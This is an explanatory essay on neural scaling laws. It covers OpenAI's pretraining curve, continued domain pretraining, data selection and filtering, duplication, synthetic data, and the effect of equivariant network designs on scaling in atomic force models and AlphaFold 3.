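In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel that the field was moving from an age of scaling (2020 to 2025) to an age of research. A year later, OpenAI's post plotted the log-perplexity of its base models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased successor. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test as a fixed snapshot of the company's own code that the models had not trained on.

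Zvi reads the plot as showing little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then steep improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. On that reading, Sutskever was speaking near the end of a long flat stretch. Progress was flat partly because companies paused scaling, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an October 2025 article on the news site Transformer. They were short of chips and had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. A run of 10²⁷ FLOPs would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months.

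The steep stretch is good evidence that pretraining still improves, and Raschka reads it that way, though there are some doubts about the measurement. Zvi mentions that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. But Microsoft then reported 0.819 for MAI-2 Base on the same test with the same tokenizer, close to the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol base model. OpenAI is therefore not the only company to have got well below GPT-4's score.

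The plot is much weaker evidence that scale caused the improvement, because its horizontal axis is the date, and between any two models OpenAI changed the compute, the data and the training methods together. Raschka would like to see the same plot against training FLOPs. He also suspects that some of the gains in pretraining come from working out how much code to put in the training mix, which would directly raise scores on a test made of code. OpenAI attributes the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation, but it doesn't separate the effect of research from that of compute.

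The scaling law also can't separate the effect of scale from that of better data and methods while the floor is unknown. A frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs uses 25 times the compute of GPT-4. With an exponent of 0.178 and a floor of 0.50, lowering the score from 0.91 to 0.76 through compute alone would take about 13 times as much, so scale could account for the whole drop. If the floor is 0.65, it would take about 125 times as much, so better data and methods must account for the rest. To settle this, OpenAI would have to train models of several sizes with one fixed recipe and publish the losses.

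Sutskever's statement is more consistent with the plot than it might seem. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him as saying that the field was back in the age of research, "just with big computers", which is close to OpenAI's own explanation of its 2026 results. His doubt that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything looks weaker now that a model at 0.76 has produced groundbreaking mathematics.

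### Refining one domain from a general model

Someone who wants finer resolution in a single domain rarely trains a model from nothing. The usual method is to take a general model and continue its pretraining on text from the domain. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured how the cost of that second stage depends on the first. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on D₁ tokens of web pages, of which only about 0.3 per cent was mathematics or code, and then on D₂ tokens of code or mathematics. More than 450 runs, including some that enlarged the model instead of changing the domain, fitted the formula

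L = L₀ + A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−(α₂ − α₃ × log D₁))

A longer first stage lowers the constant factor, so the model starts its domain training in a better position, but it also shrinks the exponent of the second stage, so each further token of domain text helps less. Liew and Kato found that models with a longer first stage received larger adjustment signals in the second. They suggest that heavy training leaves the parameters in a region where small changes have large effects, which makes further learning difficult.

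In a model with 100 million parameters, each tenfold increase in D₁ reduced the exponent by about 0.009 for code and 0.04 for mathematics. In a joint fit to models of all sizes, the reduction for code was only about 0.002. Even a small reduction can matter when the exponent is already small. If the exponent falls from 0.12 to 0.10, halving the reducible loss takes about 1,000 times as much domain text instead of about 320 times.

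The formula predicts that a lightly trained base model will eventually overtake a heavily trained one, but Liew and Kato could not confirm this. In one test, they doubled the size of a model with 500 million parameters by copying its layers, then continued training on web text in a second stage. The version with a base trained on 74 billion tokens stayed ahead of the one with a base trained on 9 billion, but its lead shrank from 0.008 to 0.004 as the second stage grew from 148 billion to 258 billion tokens. They also tested a much smaller model with a far longer second stage relative to its size, but random variation between runs was too large to tell which version was ahead.

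They also calculated that, for a base model with 100 billion parameters, training the enlarged model from scratch takes less compute once training reaches about 13 trillion tokens, though this extrapolates from models a hundredth of that size. They made no such estimate for a change of domain. A hospital with a few billion tokens of its own records would almost certainly do better to start from a general model, but because of the smaller exponent, the gains from adding more records should fade sooner.

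## Choosing better training data instead of more

The estimates so far assume that developers gather extra examples at random, but most random examples repeat what the model already knows. Suppose a steel clip fails above some unknown temperature between 0 and 100 degrees, and a learner must find it by testing clips. After 1,000 tests at random temperatures, the highest temperature a clip survived and the lowest at which one failed are on average about 0.2 degrees apart. Only a test inside that gap adds information, and a random test lands there about once in 500 attempts. A learner that always tests the middle of the remaining gap narrows it to less than 0.1 degrees in ten tests.

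With random tests, the error falls as 1/D, a power law with an exponent of 1. With chosen tests, the error halves each time, and this exponential decay eventually falls below any power law. Data selection means choosing the training examples instead of taking them at random, with the aim of getting the same benefit in real domains.

Developers usually can't order new examples and have to pick from an existing collection. If the clip tests are already done, reaching a gap of 0.2 degrees still takes a collection of about 1,000, but ten of them, picked in the right order, are enough to train on. From a collection of a million, about twenty are enough. The training set grows by one example each time the collection doubles, but the error still falls only as 1 over the size of the collection. Selection can therefore save most of the training compute, though it doesn't reduce the number of examples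 that have to be collected.

### Hard and easy examples

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, worked out what selection could achieve for a perceptron, the simplest neural network. A perceptron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes or no according to the sign of the total. As in Sharma and Kaplan's experiments, a teacher labels a large collection of random inputs and a student learns to imitate it, but here both are perceptrons. An example is easy if it lies far from the boundary where the teacher's answer changes, and hard if it lies close. Selection takes four steps:

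1. Train a trial student briefly on the whole collection.
2. Use it to estimate how far each example lies from the boundary.
3. Keep the fraction of examples that lie closest.
4. Train a new student on those alone.

Without selection, the student's error falls as a power law with an exponent of 1, as in the random clip tests. If the developer always keeps the same fraction of the collection, the error falls exponentially at first and then returns to an exponent of 1. The error keeps falling at least exponentially with the number of examples kept only if the developer keeps a smaller fraction as the collection grows.

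Hard examples are the better choice only when data are plentiful. They give fine-grained information about the decision boundary, which is useless to a student model that has not yet roughly located it. When data are scarce, easy examples work better because they show roughly where the boundary is. Sorscher and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained an image network on CIFAR-10.

The exponential gain also depends on a nearly perfect ranking. If the trial student's weights point 10 degrees away from the teacher's, keeping less than 24 per cent of a large collection brings no further benefit. At 20 degrees the limit is 46 per cent. Past that limit the error follows a power law again. On SVHN, the collection of house numbers, the error returned to a power law when the ranking came from a network trained for 4 passes over the data, but not when it came from one trained for 40. A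 perfect ranking requires already knowing the boundary, so the full gain is available only to someone who already has a good model.

### Results on photographs

Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. On all three, error fell faster than a power law when they kept smaller fractions of larger collections. Selection helped most when the network was pretrained on other pictures. A network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet did as well after further training on a tenth of CIFAR-10 as on all of it.

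The gains on ImageNet were small. Most of the ten rankings tested did poorly, and the best made it possible to discard about 20 per cent of the pictures without losing accuracy, which is equivalent to at most a 1.25-fold increase in data. One of the best needs no labels. It groups similar pictures together and treats those farthest from the centre of their group as hard. ImageNet's makers had already removed many uninformative pictures, which may have left less to gain. Networks trained on the smaller sets also often improved with longer training, which uses up part of the compute saved.

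Ayed and Hayou (2023) argue in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* that rankings of this kind generally fail when a developer keeps about 30 per cent of the data or less, the range where selection would have to work to beat a power law. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with data selected by three popular rankings, and below 30 per cent all three were consistently worse than a random sample of the same size.

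Ranking examples and keeping only those past a cut-off removes whole regions of the domain, however much data the developer collects. Hard examples also include those with unlikely labels. In one experiment, yes was the more probable answer in one half of the domain and no in the other, with exceptions in both. The hardest 20 per cent consisted mostly of the exceptions, so a model trained on them learned the pattern backwards. Ayed and Hayou prove that for a large enough network, any ranking that uses labels like these leaves a higher error than random selection would, even with unlimited data, which means the selection raises the floor in the scaling formula.

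Their remedy is to make 90 per cent of the examples they keep selected ones and draw the other 10 per cent at random from the rest, weighted more heavily to represent the discarded data. The excess error then disappears with enough data. In the yes-or-no experiment this method needed a third to a half as much data as random selection, but it did worse than random selection when they kept only a tenth of the collection. Selection beat the power law on artificial data with a straight boundary but not on curved or noisy data, and they leave open whether the remedy can change that. Since Sorscher and colleagues also find a lower limit on the fraction of data it is useful to keep whenever the ranking is imperfect, the two studies disagree mainly about how good a ranking can become.

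### When selection changes the exponent

*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) makes the clearest theoretical case that selecting data can change the exponent. It analyses a linear student that learns yes-or-no answers by minimizing the squared error. If the student trains on all the data, its error falls with an exponent of 1/2. The best selection raises the exponent to 1 and keeps only about two examples per input variable, however large the collection.

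| Examples collected per input variable | Error with all the data | Error with the best selection | Share of data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4% | 0.23% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.24% | 0.0023% | 0.02% |

The improvement comes from removing a mismatch between the student and its task. Squared error penalizes any output other than 1 for a yes, but the student's output grows steadily with distance from the boundary, so it overshoots on easy examples and undershoots on hard ones, and this mismatch acts like noise. The best selection keeps a thin band of examples at nearly the same small distance from the boundary, where the mismatch almost vanishes. Keeping the hardest examples instead gives the same exponent, but the error is about 15 per cent higher.

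An exponent of 1 is also the best rate any learner could reach from the whole collection, and Sorscher's student reached it without selection. In this theory, then, selection makes up for a learner that uses its data inefficiently. The theory also assumes that the labels are always right and that whoever ranks the examples already knows the true boundary. With fewer examples than input variables, Dohmatob finds that the student should train on the easiest 54 per cent if the ranking is perfect and on everything if it is poor. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025), a survey of selection methods, likewise reports that keeping easy examples works better when most of the data must be discarded. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) derives exact scaling laws for rules that keep the easiest or the hardest examples, and the best rule again depends on the conditions.

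Both perceptron theories use a flat boundary, but in a real domain the boundary between two answers may bend. Sharma and Kaplan's cells give a rough idea of what selection can achieve in that case. To locate the boundary to within a distance s in a domain with d directions of variation, random examples have to fill all s^(−d) cells, while selected ones have to fill only the s^(−(d−1)) cells that the boundary passes through. Selection therefore raises the exponent at which s shrinks with the number of examples from 1/d to 1/(d−1). With two directions the exponent doubles, from 0.5 to 1, but with ten it rises only from 0.100 to 0.111. The clip has one direction, so its boundary is a single point and the gain is exponential. If the answer is a quantity that varies everywhere, such as the force on an atom, every cell matters, and selection can only lower the constant factor by spacing the examples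 more evenly.

Selecting data helps more in domains made of many separate cases with a long tail. In the earlier example, 10,000 random examples left an error of 0.69 per cent. One example of each of the 10,000 most common cases would leave 0.006 per cent, and the exponent would rise from 1/2 to 1. But the rarest of those cases appears about once in 160 million random examples, so the developer would again need a very large collection to pick from.

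### How much better data has helped language models

For language models, the simplest assumption is that each token of well-chosen text is worth several ordinary tokens. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) therefore proposes adding data-quality parameters to Chinchilla's formula. If each selected token is worth three ordinary ones, the data term becomes B × (3D)^(−β). With the re-fitted β of 0.366, this term is a third lower at every dataset size, and the exponent is unchanged.

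In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured how much public improvements in data have helped. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one openly published recipe for building and training a model, starting with GPT-2 and ending with OLMo-2, and one public text collection. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection, UltraFineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole web, and its makers filtered it with a program trained to predict which text improves a model.

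They then trained models on combinations of recipes and collections with up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, about a two-millionth of GPT-4's training compute. Loss on a fixed text would have favoured whichever collection resembled that text, so they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. These scores are noisier than losses, so they repeated runs from different random starts.

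At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12.0-fold, and the better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent. The sum of a recipe effect and a data effect explained 88 per cent of the variance in the scores, so a developer could get most of the benefit of either without the other.

If the gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, well below the threefold a year that Ord cites for better algorithms. Part of the difference may come from methods that help only in large runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes innovations that give little or no benefit at small scale and a growing one as compute increases. Patel and Han similarly argue that the main value of better model designs was to make very large runs possible, by preventing training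 from becoming unstable or running out of memory, which their experiment could not measure.

They also expect the data improvements to matter less for larger models. A small model has little capacity, so its developer has to choose its training text carefully, while a large model can still learn useful things from poor text. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), an earlier post on Beren's blog, argued that data was important but also noted signs that algorithms were starting to contribute more. The test results are also open to doubt, because Beren remarks that curated text tends to resemble the benchmarks, and the filter in the 2025 collection was built to raise performance.

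The 12-fold figure comes from a single compute budget, so it doesn't show whether better data made the scaling curve steeper. There is evidence that the benefit of filtering shrinks with scale.

### Why filtering stops paying in large models

Mohri and colleagues took 670 million tokens of Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, keeping between 2 and 50 per cent of the text. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version for increasing lengths of time. With little compute, the unfiltered text gave the worst results. For models of 330 million parameters or more, it eventually beat all five filtered versions. For the smallest model, there was no sign that it would overtake most of them.

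To see how much bad data a model could tolerate, they then added documents with their words in random order. These hurt the 15-million-parameter model, but the 330-million-parameter model ended up doing better with them than without, even when shuffled text made up two-thirds of the total. Shuffled text still shows which words occur together, and a model with enough capacity can learn this without confusing shuffled text with normal prose. The benefit did not extend to the first word of a document, where the model cannot tell whether the text is shuffled.

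False statements would probably be more harmful, because a model can't tell them from true ones by their form. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for documents on four subjects from a knowledge test, and those supporting the correct answers outnumbered those contradicting them by more than ten to one. Their conclusion applies to ordinary pretraining on web text of that quality.

A filter therefore lowers the loss at small budgets but makes the curve flatter, whereas a substitute for scale should make it steeper. The larger the collection, the more training it takes for unfiltered text to overtake filtered text. In a model with 1 billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook one of the standard filters after about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten passes over 10 billion. For a collection the size of the whole web, the crossing point lies far beyond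 today's training budgets, so for now filtering helps.

### Texts with the same meaning

Documents with different text can still be redundant as training data, and more so for larger models. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) measured this by comparing the gradients of 1,000 web documents with those of their translations into Chinese, French or German. A document's gradient is the list of parameter adjustments that training on it would cause. In weak models, the gradients of a document and its translation were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English documents. In stronger models they were clearly more alike, so training on the translation after the original adds less.

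The useful sample then depends on the model as well as on the text. If a collection contains K distinct meanings and a developer trains on n documents, the number of effectively independent documents is

n / (1 + ρ × (n − 1) / K)

where ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how far documents with the same meaning push the parameters in the same direction. The table uses this formula for a collection with 100 million distinct meanings.

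| Documents trained on | Effective number, weak model (ρ = 0.1) | Effective number, strong model (ρ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 91 million | 56 million |
| 1 billion | 500 million | 111 million |
| 10 billion | 909 million | 123 million |

The ceiling is K/ρ, so it falls as the model improves. Large collections also contain more near-repeats than you would predict from small ones. Kazdan and colleagues compared the meanings of up to 100 million documents from an already deduplicated collection. As they added documents, the distance from each one to its nearest neighbour shrank along a power law up to about a million documents, but much faster beyond 10 million.

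They could not train models large enough to recognize shared meaning, so they used exact repeats as a worst case. They drew training documents from pools of 100,000 to 100 million and trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters. The smaller models followed the usual scaling curve even with few unique documents, while the larger ones did increasingly worse than it predicted. A scaling law fitted to the small models would therefore underestimate the loss of a large one. A correction based on K brought the average prediction error below 1 per cent.

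This fits with the success of unfiltered text. Both results suggest that large models need more distinct content, which strict filters remove and repeated or reworded documents cannot provide.

### Synthetic data

If distinct human text is limited, developers can use models to generate more training data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that this works best in mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is easier than finding it. A model can generate many problems and solutions, the developer keeps only those that pass the check, and this filtering adds information that the model's own output lacks.

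Training data can also be selected as it is generated. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) compares an image classifier trained on a fixed set of generated pictures with one trained on pictures generated because they were informative. The second reached the same accuracy with 7.5 times less data on a 100-class version of ImageNet, and higher accuracy with 20 times less data on the full 1,000 classes. Selecting too strictly lowered accuracy. A generator can produce hard examples on demand, so there is no need to search a huge collection for them, but the quality of the examples is limited by the generator.

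Without such checks, one known weakness of synthetic data is its lack of variety. When Kazdan and colleagues repeated their comparison of meanings on 44 million documents written entirely by models, near-repeats began to accumulate at about a tenth of the dataset size at which they did in web text.

Models trained on the output of earlier models can also inherit their errors, and researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. Dohmatob analyses a student that learns from a teacher whose weights are partly wrong. A student trained on all the data copies the teacher's mistakes, however many examples it sees. Someone who knows the direction of the true weights can remove part of the error by keeping only a tiny share of the examples, in this case the easiest. Even then, halving the remaining excess error requires going from 100 examples per input variable to 100 million.

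Outsiders have a harder time judging whether synthetic text has extended the supply of training data for large language models. Patel and Han did not test this, and they think progress in pretraining will stall if the gains from synthetic text prove limited.

### How to test a selection method

A developer who claims that better data can replace more data should be able to show it with a test like this:

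1. Choose the measure first. Use held-out examples from the target domain and scores on real tasks.
2. Pick at least four data sizes that cover a factor of 100 or more.
3. At each size, train one model on selected examples and an identical model on a random sample with the same number of tokens, using the same compute. Count the compute spent on ranking the examples. For one of the rankings that Ayed and Hayou tested, this can equal ten training passes over the data.
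4. Try both a fixed fraction of the collection and a fraction that shrinks as the collection grows, and report the size of the collection each time.
5. Repeat every run from several random starts, then fit each curve with its own floor and compare the slopes.
6. Do the whole test again with a larger model, since a filter that helps a small one may hold back a large one.

The table shows possible results for three hypothetical methods. Each entry is the loss above the floor, relative to the loss above the floor when training on a random sample of 1 billion tokens.

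| Training data | 1 billion tokens | 10 billion | 100 billion | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Selection that lowers the constant factor | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Selection that raises the exponent | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Selection that stops helping | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

The lower constant factor has the same effect as about twice as much data at every size. The higher exponent has the same effect as about 1.4 times as much data at first and about six times as much at 100 billion tokens. The last method would have ranked first in a test at 1 billion tokens alone, but it loses its advantage by 100 billion tokens, and beyond that a random sample is better.

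## Building known structure into the model

A developer can build facts about the domain into a model so that it does not have to learn them. For example, the laws of physics are the same in every direction, so a developer can design a model of the forces between atoms that works the same way whichever direction a molecule faces.

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known argument against building known structure into models. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, Sutton concluded that general methods that can use increasing amounts of computation eventually outperform the alternatives by a wide margin. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing budget will stay the same, which makes adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a model. But computation keeps getting cheaper, so soon after a typical project ends, a general method can use far more of it.

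On a log-log plot of loss against scale, this claim means that the lines cross. Built-in knowledge gives a lower loss at small scale, but the general method has the steeper slope and overtakes it. An older view among scaling researchers, supported by results from Hestness and colleagues, is that a better design only lowers the constant factor, which makes the lines parallel. Correct structure might also make the line steeper, so that its advantage grows with scale. A funder with a large budget should avoid special designs if the lines cross and pay for them if the advantage grows.

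### What equivariance guarantees

Suppose the force on one atom in a molecule points north. Rotating the whole molecule a quarter turn clockwise turns the force to the east and leaves the molecule's energy unchanged. An ordinary network that takes the atoms' coordinates as input doesn't have this rule built in. The rotated molecule has different coordinates, so the network may predict a different energy and a force that points the wrong way.

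A function f is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output to match. For a molecule x and any rotation R,

f(Rx) = R f(x)

Researchers call the output invariant if it does not change at all, as with the energy.

A developer can build the network so that this equation holds exactly for any parameter values. Alternatively, they can train an ordinary network on randomly rotated copies of the examples (data augmentation) or add a penalty to the loss for wrong answers on rotated copies. These two methods encourage the symmetry but don't guarantee it.

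The simplest exact design gives the network only the distances between atoms, which don't change under rotation, but this discards directions. An atom with two neighbours, both one unit away, receives the same two numbers whether the neighbours are at a right angle or on opposite sides of it, and the network has to work out the difference indirectly from other distances. A richer design lets each atom carry quantities that rotate with the molecule. Quantities of higher order hold more angular detail. Order 0 is a plain number, order 1 is an arrow with three components, order 2 has five components and order 4 has nine. The network combines them only through operations that keep the equation true.

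### Why a symmetry should save examples

Mathematicians call the set of transformations that leave a problem unchanged its group, and write the number of transformations as |G|. For example, a disc with a coloured pattern that repeats every 30 degrees is unchanged by 12 rotations, so |G| = 12. An ordinary learner needs examples from all round the disc. A learner with the symmetry built in maps every example to the same 30-degree slice, so it only has to learn the pattern there. It should therefore need about 1/|G| as many examples for the same accuracy, or a twelfth as many for this disc.

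A symmetry of this kind lowers only the constant factor of the data term, as well-chosen text does. With 12 rotations and a data exponent of 0.31, the term is 54 per cent smaller at every dataset size.

Rotations in three dimensions form an infinite group, so the simple rule doesn't apply, but a rough count is still possible. Covering every orientation of a molecule takes about 15,000 orientations at a spacing of 10 degrees and about 120,000 at 5 degrees. The saving from built-in rotation therefore grows as the answers get finer, which means a higher exponent. If the exponent depends only on the number of directions of variation, as in Sharma and Kaplan's theory, the rise should be small. A molecule of 27 atoms has 81 coordinates and rotation accounts for three of them, so removing it would raise the exponent by about 4 per cent.

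### Forces from a few hundred structures

Chemists can calculate the forces between atoms from quantum mechanics, but the calculations are slow, so they train neural networks to imitate the results. Each training example requires one of these slow calculations, so it helps if a network can learn from fewer examples. *E(3)-equivariant graph neural networks for data-efficient and accurate interatomic potentials* (Batzner, Musaelian and colleagues, 2022) introduces NequIP, an equivariant network for this task.

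To isolate the effect of equivariance, NequIP's developers trained versions of the model with quantities up to order 0, 1, 2 and 3 on between 10 and 1,000 snapshots of liquid water. The versions that included order 1 (vectors) or higher had a lower force error than the order 0 version at every dataset size, and their error followed a steeper line on a log-log plot against dataset size. This surprised the team, because earlier methods had all shown roughly the same slope on the same data. Going beyond order 1 reduced the error further but did not make the line steeper. Tests on aspirin with 1,000 training structures also showed one large gain followed by smaller ones. The force error, in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström, was 42.2 at order 0, 12.6 at order 1, 8.5 at order 2 and 8.2 at order 3.

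The slope of the line can be calculated from their results on a lithium-conducting solid. The force error fell from 97.8 with 10 structures to 25.8 with 100 and 7.7 with 1,000, which gives an exponent of about 0.55. At that rate, halving the error takes about 3.5 times as many structures.

The order-0 version of NequIP also obeys the rotation rule, because it uses only distances. The steeper slope therefore came from carrying directions through the network, not from the symmetry alone. The review *Machine learning and data-driven methods in computational surface and interface science* describes a similar comparison for hydrogen molecules splitting apart on copper, where a network with directional features also needed fewer training points than one with only distances.

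The most quoted result is less clear-cut, because it shows a thousandfold saving in data for forces but not for energies. Batzner and colleagues trained NequIP on 133 structures of water and ice and compared it with DeepMD, an earlier network trained on 133,500. When they trained mainly on forces, NequIP's force error on liquid water was 11.6, against 40.4 for DeepMD. But its energy errors were larger on all four parts of the data, and more than ten times larger on two kinds of ice. Giving energies more weight narrowed that gap but raised the force errors to about DeepMD's level. Each structure supplies three force values for every atom but only one energy, so the training set contains far more force data than energy data.

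### Rigid bodies and a constant factor

Batzner and colleagues varied the data over a small range and did not measure compute. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, measured both. They simulated scenes in which 3 to 10 solid objects fell and collided, and trained models to predict the positions of every object's corners from the two previous snapshots. They compared a standard transformer with an equivariant one that was otherwise as similar as possible.

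In the first experiment, every model used 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and the number of unique training tokens ranged from 2 million to 200 billion. With little data, the standard transformer did much worse than the equivariant one. Data augmentation closed this gap when training passed over the same examples thousands of times, but it made no difference when training used each example only once, since a rotated copy is then no more useful than a new scene.

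In the second experiment data was practically unlimited, and the budget ran from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The fitted curves were

standard: L = 1.03 × C^(−0.268)

equivariant: L = 0.14 × C^(−0.236)

The equivariant model had the lower loss at every compute budget, by a factor of 2.3 at the smallest and 1.8 at the largest. Brehmer and colleagues treat the two scaling lines as parallel, which is sensible because the uncertainty ranges of their exponents overlap. If extrapolated, the fitted lines would meet at about 10²⁷ FLOPs, as Sutton's argument would suggest, but that is a hundred million times the largest budget tested.

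Halving the loss is equivalent to using about 13 times the compute at the standard model's exponent, but much of that gain may disappear in practice because the FLOP counts are theoretical. Brehmer and colleagues found that two models with the same FLOP count could differ by up to tenfold in training time, and their equivariant code used the chips less efficiently.

Better use of data did not carry over to compute because equivariance raised the exponent for data from 0.38 to 0.73 but lowered the exponent for parameters from 0.91 to 0.35. The compute exponent, which combines the two, hardly changed.

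### Thirty-four million molecules

The strongest evidence that structure can change the compute exponent comes from Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025). They trained four kinds of network to predict energies and forces, each in a single pass over 34 million molecules (about 920 million atoms). All four use message passing, which repeatedly updates each atom's representation with information from its neighbours.

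The first network in the table works with raw directions and has no symmetry guarantee. EGNN carries vectors as well as plain numbers. GemNet-OC uses only quantities that rotation leaves unchanged, but these include angles defined by four atoms. The last, eSEN, carries quantities of order 2 and above.

| Network | Exponent for data | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for compute | Extra compute to halve the error |
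|---|---|---|---|---|
| No built-in symmetry | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.142 | 130 times |
| EGNN | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.403 | 5.6 times |

The last column gives the factor by which compute must grow to halve the error, 2^(1/b). The gap widens greatly with a second halving, which takes about 17,000 times the original compute for the network without symmetry and 31 times for eSEN. The compute exponent rose here because the exponents for data and parameters both rose.

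A comparison at small compute can favor the model that does worse at larger compute. With C in units of 10¹⁵ FLOPs, the fitted errors are 0.488 × C^(−0.255) for GemNet-OC and 0.703 × C^(−0.403) for eSEN. Setting the two equal gives C^0.148 = 1.44, so the curves cross at C ≈ 12, or 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. GemNet-OC has the lower fitted error below that point, and eSEN has the lower fitted error above it. A second fitting method gives almost the same crossing point.

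| Training compute (FLOPs) | Error with no built-in symmetry | Error of GemNet-OC | Error of eSEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 10¹⁶ | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 10¹⁷ | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.35 | 0.084 | 0.043 |

A laboratory that compared the designs at 10¹⁵ FLOPs would choose GemNet-OC, but at 10¹⁸ FLOPs GemNet-OC's error would be almost twice eSEN's. For the network without symmetry, the last row extrapolates a little beyond the largest run. That network would need about 33,000 times as much compute to match eSEN's error at 10¹⁷ FLOPs, if its curve stayed straight that far.

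A fit without a floor can make one exponent look smaller than another when the slope hasn't really changed, but the second fit included a floor and put it near zero for all four networks. Slow code could also cancel a gain in FLOPs, so Ngo and Ravanbakhsh fitted the curves again against hours on identical chips. The slope still improved from the unconstrained network to the high-order one.

The other explanation, which is harder to dismiss, is that the networks differ in more than symmetry. GemNet-OC, which has no directional quantities, scaled better than EGNN, which does. But GemNet-OC also looked at neighbours up to 10 ångströms away, while the others stopped at 6. The network without symmetry got worse with more layers, so Ngo and Ravanbakhsh kept it at five and only widened it. The cleanest comparison is within eSEN, where raising the highest order from 2 to 4, with the rest of the design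 unchanged, improved the compute exponent. In the much smaller water experiments with NequIP, though, going above order 1 had not changed the slope for data.

Theory does not explain the size of the effect either. Removing three directions of variation would raise an exponent from 0.142 to 0.403 only if the molecules varied in fewer than five directions in total, and they have about 81 coordinates on average. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that symmetry must do more than reduce the dimension, but they leave open what else it does.

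They also tested whether training could replace the built-in guarantee. They gave the unconstrained network five randomly rotated copies of each molecule and penalized wrong answers on them. The exponent for data rose slightly, the exponent for parameters fell, and the exponent for compute did not change. Each molecule took six times as much compute to process, which works out to about 28 per cent more error for the same compute.

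Augmentation was more useful when data was scarce. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained on 1 per cent of the molecules for 100 passes. Without augmentation, the unconstrained network eventually overfit and stopped following its power law. Augmenting with random rotations restored the old exponent of 0.14 but did not improve it, and the gap with eSEN kept growing with compute. Averaging the network's predictions over several rotations of each test molecule lowered only the constant factor, and the benefit soon ran out.

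### Why the two compute studies disagree

Brehmer and colleagues found parallel lines, while Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found lines that spread apart, possibly because they used different baselines. Brehmer and colleagues used a transformer, the general-purpose design that a follower of Sutton would choose. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out plain transformers because they became unstable in training, so their comparison shows that high-order symmetry beats a fairly weak general method, but not that it would beat a well-tuned transformer by a growing margin.

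Brehmer's baseline also had built-in structure. It treated the objects' surfaces as an unordered set, so shuffling them could not change the answer, and it moved each object as one rigid piece. This rigidity rule improved the results substantially in early tests. The comparison therefore measured what rotation adds to a model that already has other correct structure.

Training Brehmer's two transformers on Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's molecules would help settle whether built-in rotational symmetry improves the scaling exponent or only gives a constant-factor gain. Until somebody does that, a forecaster can count on the constant factor in problems of this kind. A better exponent is a reasonable hope for forces between atoms, but the evidence comes from single-chip runs of networks with well under 100 million parameters.

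### AlphaFold 3 and symmetries that a transformer learns

The best-known recent model in structural biology, AlphaFold 3, has less known structure built in than its predecessor. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shape of a protein, has rotational symmetry built into its design. AlphaFold 3, presented by Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, does not. According to *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction*, it works directly on the raw coordinates of atoms and no longer needs the reference frames and twist angles that AlphaFold 2 attached to each amino acid. That allowed a single model to handle proteins, DNA, RNA and small drug-like molecules. According to another review, *How the technologies behind self-driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT,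 and DALL-E2 are changing structural biology*, the part of AlphaFold 3 that produces the shape drops nearly everything that people had credited for AlphaFold 2's success.

This supports Sutton, because special structure became a hindrance when the domain widened, and a more general design replaced it. It is weaker evidence about scaling, because the designers changed the method of generating shapes and the range of molecules along with the symmetry. Nobody can tell from the finished model how well an equivariant version with the same compute would have performed.

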